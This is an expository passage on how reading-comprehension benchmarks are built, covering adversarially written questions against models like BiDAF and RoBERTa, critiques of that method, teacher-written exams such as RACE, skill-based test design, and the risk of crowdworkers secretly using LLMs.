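The most direct way to get questions that models can't answer is to let workers test their questions on a model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) gave workers paragraphs from SQuAD's articles and asked them, as usual, to write a question and highlight its answer. A model trained on SQuAD answered immediately, and the worker kept trying until the model was wrong, meaning its answer had an F1 of 40 or less against the worker's. The researchers did this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa in turn and collected 12,000 questions against each.

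Workers wrote different questions when they wrote against a model. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. Workers also asked fewer "when" questions and more "why" questions, and more of the questions required comparison or outside knowledge. The questions were harder for people too. One worker's answers, scored against the question writer's, had an F1 of 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. These scores are inflated because the researchers had already dropped every test question on which none of three workers matched the writer.

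Questions written to defeat one model were much easier for a later one. BiDAF had an F1 of 5.5 on the test questions written to defeat it, but RoBERTa reached 74.1 on them after training on SQuAD and all three new sets, about four points below people. Some of the difficulty was specific to one trained copy of a model. BERT matched none of the answers exactly on the 1,000 development questions written to defeat it, because workers had kept only questions it missed. When Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT again from a different random starting point, it matched 19.7% of them.

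That result illustrates Bowman and Dahl's main objection to building tests this way. Suppose two equally good models each miss 10% of all questions, mostly different ones, and a benchmark keeps only the questions that the first model misses. The first model then scores 0 and the second about 90. A developer could therefore climb the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes but just as many.

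Bowman and Dahl's second objection is that the method removes questions on skills the opposing model already has. If that model handles negation well, few questions about negation will survive, and a later model that ignores "not" will lose almost no points. They direct both objections at Dynabench, a set of benchmarks for which a broad group of people try to fool a reference model. Its documentation justifies the approach by noting that ordinary benchmarks saturate and contain artifacts. Bowman and Dahl accept this complaint but think the approach hides the abilities a benchmark should measure.

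Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues provide evidence on both objections, because half of their workers tried to write questions that UnifiedQA would get wrong and half wrote freely. On questions with agreed answers, writing against UnifiedQA lowered its accuracy from 75.9% to 29.0%. The average for eight other models fell from 85.2% to 70.5%, and human accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. The questions were therefore harder for models in general, but about two-thirds of UnifiedQA's loss was specific to that model. The difficult questions were also less varied. Workers learned that UnifiedQA often got "how many" questions and generic ones such as "which of the following is correct?" wrong, and wrote more of them.

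Continually updating the opposing model might answer both objections. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) imitates years of such work in a small experiment. Workers wrote hypotheses for the same premises over 20 rounds, with no opposing model, a fixed one, or one that changed from round to round. The experiment measured which kind of data trains the most robust model, not which makes the fairest test. A test built with a changing model would still consist of questions chosen because some model failed them.

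Questions written to fool a model have more support as training material. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, and its F1 on a subset of DROP was 55.4, compared with 39.4 after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions. Its F1 on SQuAD was less than three points lower than with SQuAD training.

Bowman and Dahl do see a use for occasional competitions in which people try to defeat several systems and organisers compare how hard each one is to beat. Such a contest doesn't select questions by one model's errors. Bartolo and colleagues' data allow a small comparison of this kind. Workers' questions beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%, which ranks the models in the same order as their SQuAD scores.

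### Questions written by teachers

Teachers write exam questions to test whether students have understood a text. Lai and colleagues built *RACE* from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18, collected from three public websites. Removing duplicates and questions that depended on pictures left 97,687 multiple-choice questions on 27,933 passages.

One passage is set in an English village about 150 years ago, when the recipient of a letter paid the postage. A mailman brings a letter to a girl called Alice Brown. She looks at the envelope, hands it back and says she doesn't have enough money. A gentleman pays for her, and she tells him that there is nothing inside. The sender, Tom, had put signs on the envelope to show that he was well and had found work. One question asks why she handed the letter back. A reader who matches words will choose "she had no money to pay the postage", which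 is almost exactly what she says. The right answer is that she already knew the letter's message.

Simple word matching did poorly on the exams overall. A program that picks the option sharing the most distinctive words with some stretch of the passage got 32.2% right, against 25% for guessing. The same program got 51.5% on *MCTest*, the set of short stories written by crowdworkers. Lai and colleagues also report that 59.2% of RACE's questions require reasoning within or across sentences, compared with 20.5% of SQuAD's. These two percentages are only roughly comparable, because different teams labelled the datasets and the crowdworkers who labelled RACE got about a quarter of its questions wrong.

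The human ceiling of 94.5% that Lai and colleagues give for RACE is the share of questions that the researchers judged to have one clear, correct answer, not a score that any group of people achieved. The only people whose answers they scored were crowdworkers, who got 73.3%. Nobody had recorded how the students who sat these exams performed. The best model in 2017 got 44.1%. By 2022, a version of DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, had reached 86.8%, according to Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues. That was above the crowdworkers' score but below the ceiling, so whether the model had reached "human level" depended on which figure was used.

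Good exam questions for people can be poor tests of language models. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how well a language model will handle harder numbers. Exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although rewording can change a model's answer. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material.

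### Saying what comprehension is before testing it

Tests made with crowdworkers, teachers or opposing models all let the question writer decide what to test. Some researchers argue that the test's makers should decide this before anyone writes questions. In the 2020 paper that divides comprehension into three layers, Sugawara and colleagues define successful reading as building the mental picture that best explains the text and what the reader already knows. This picture covers time, place, cause, people's intentions, and the people and things involved.

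For stories, Dunietz and colleagues (2020) propose a template of questions about where and when things happened, what caused them and why the characters acted as they did. Test makers can use the template to check whether their questions cover the story, whereas SQuAD's workers asked about whatever caught their attention.

Sugawara and colleagues also borrow a checklist from the theory of psychological testing. It includes wide coverage of skills, reliable scoring and agreement with other measures of the same ability. They put most weight on evidence that a system reaches the right answer by the right process. To get that evidence, they suggest removing questions that a model can answer from damaged or incomplete items, and making the system explain its answer as part of the task. MuSiQue used the first method when it filtered out steps that a model could skip.

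Nangia and colleagues found some support for specifying in advance what kinds of questions to write. They used the answers of 90 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in their four sets and in two earlier ones, QuAIL and CosmosQA. QuAIL required nine types of question for each passage, and CosmosQA encouraged questions about causes and everyday reasoning. Both were harder than all four of the new sets, including the one written with expert feedback. The earlier sets also used different kinds of text, such as blogs and personal stories, which might have explained the gap, but Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues later found that the source of a passage had little effect on difficulty.

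Bowman and Dahl think this approach is worth pursuing but doubt that a suitable list of skills exists for most language tasks, or that any list would be complete. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, go further. They argue that no finite dataset can represent an ability as broad as general language understanding, however carefully its items are chosen. They also argue that the makers of collections such as GLUE assembled tasks that were easily available and then described the result as a test of that ability.

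Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, though reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what the definition described, and just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

### When the crowd uses a language model

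Benchmark makers now often use LLMs to write test items. In the same review, 31.2% of the benchmarks included LLM-generated items. Their makers disclosed this, so other researchers can take it into account. But a crowdworker can also ask an LLM for a question without telling anyone, and a worker paid by the question has a financial incentive to do so. Disabling copy and paste, as SQuAD's makers did, would not stop someone from retyping the output.

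The work of Gardner and colleagues suggests that a large crowd helps because people's writing habits differ and partly cancel out. If many workers use the same LLM, their writing shares its patterns, and a dataset with hundreds of registered writers may in effect have only one. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets, but in that case doing so would no longer ensure that the two sets differ in style.

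Careless work would also be harder to spot if crowdworkers used LLMs. More than half of the copied explanations in Nangia and colleagues' experiment were in poor English, which an LLM would have corrected. Reviewers would have to judge whether a fluent question was any good, which is where the experiment's crowdworkers agreed least.

The larger threat is to the human baseline, which usually comes from crowdworkers' answers. If some of those workers use an LLM to answer the questions, the human score will partly reflect the LLM's performance instead of people's.
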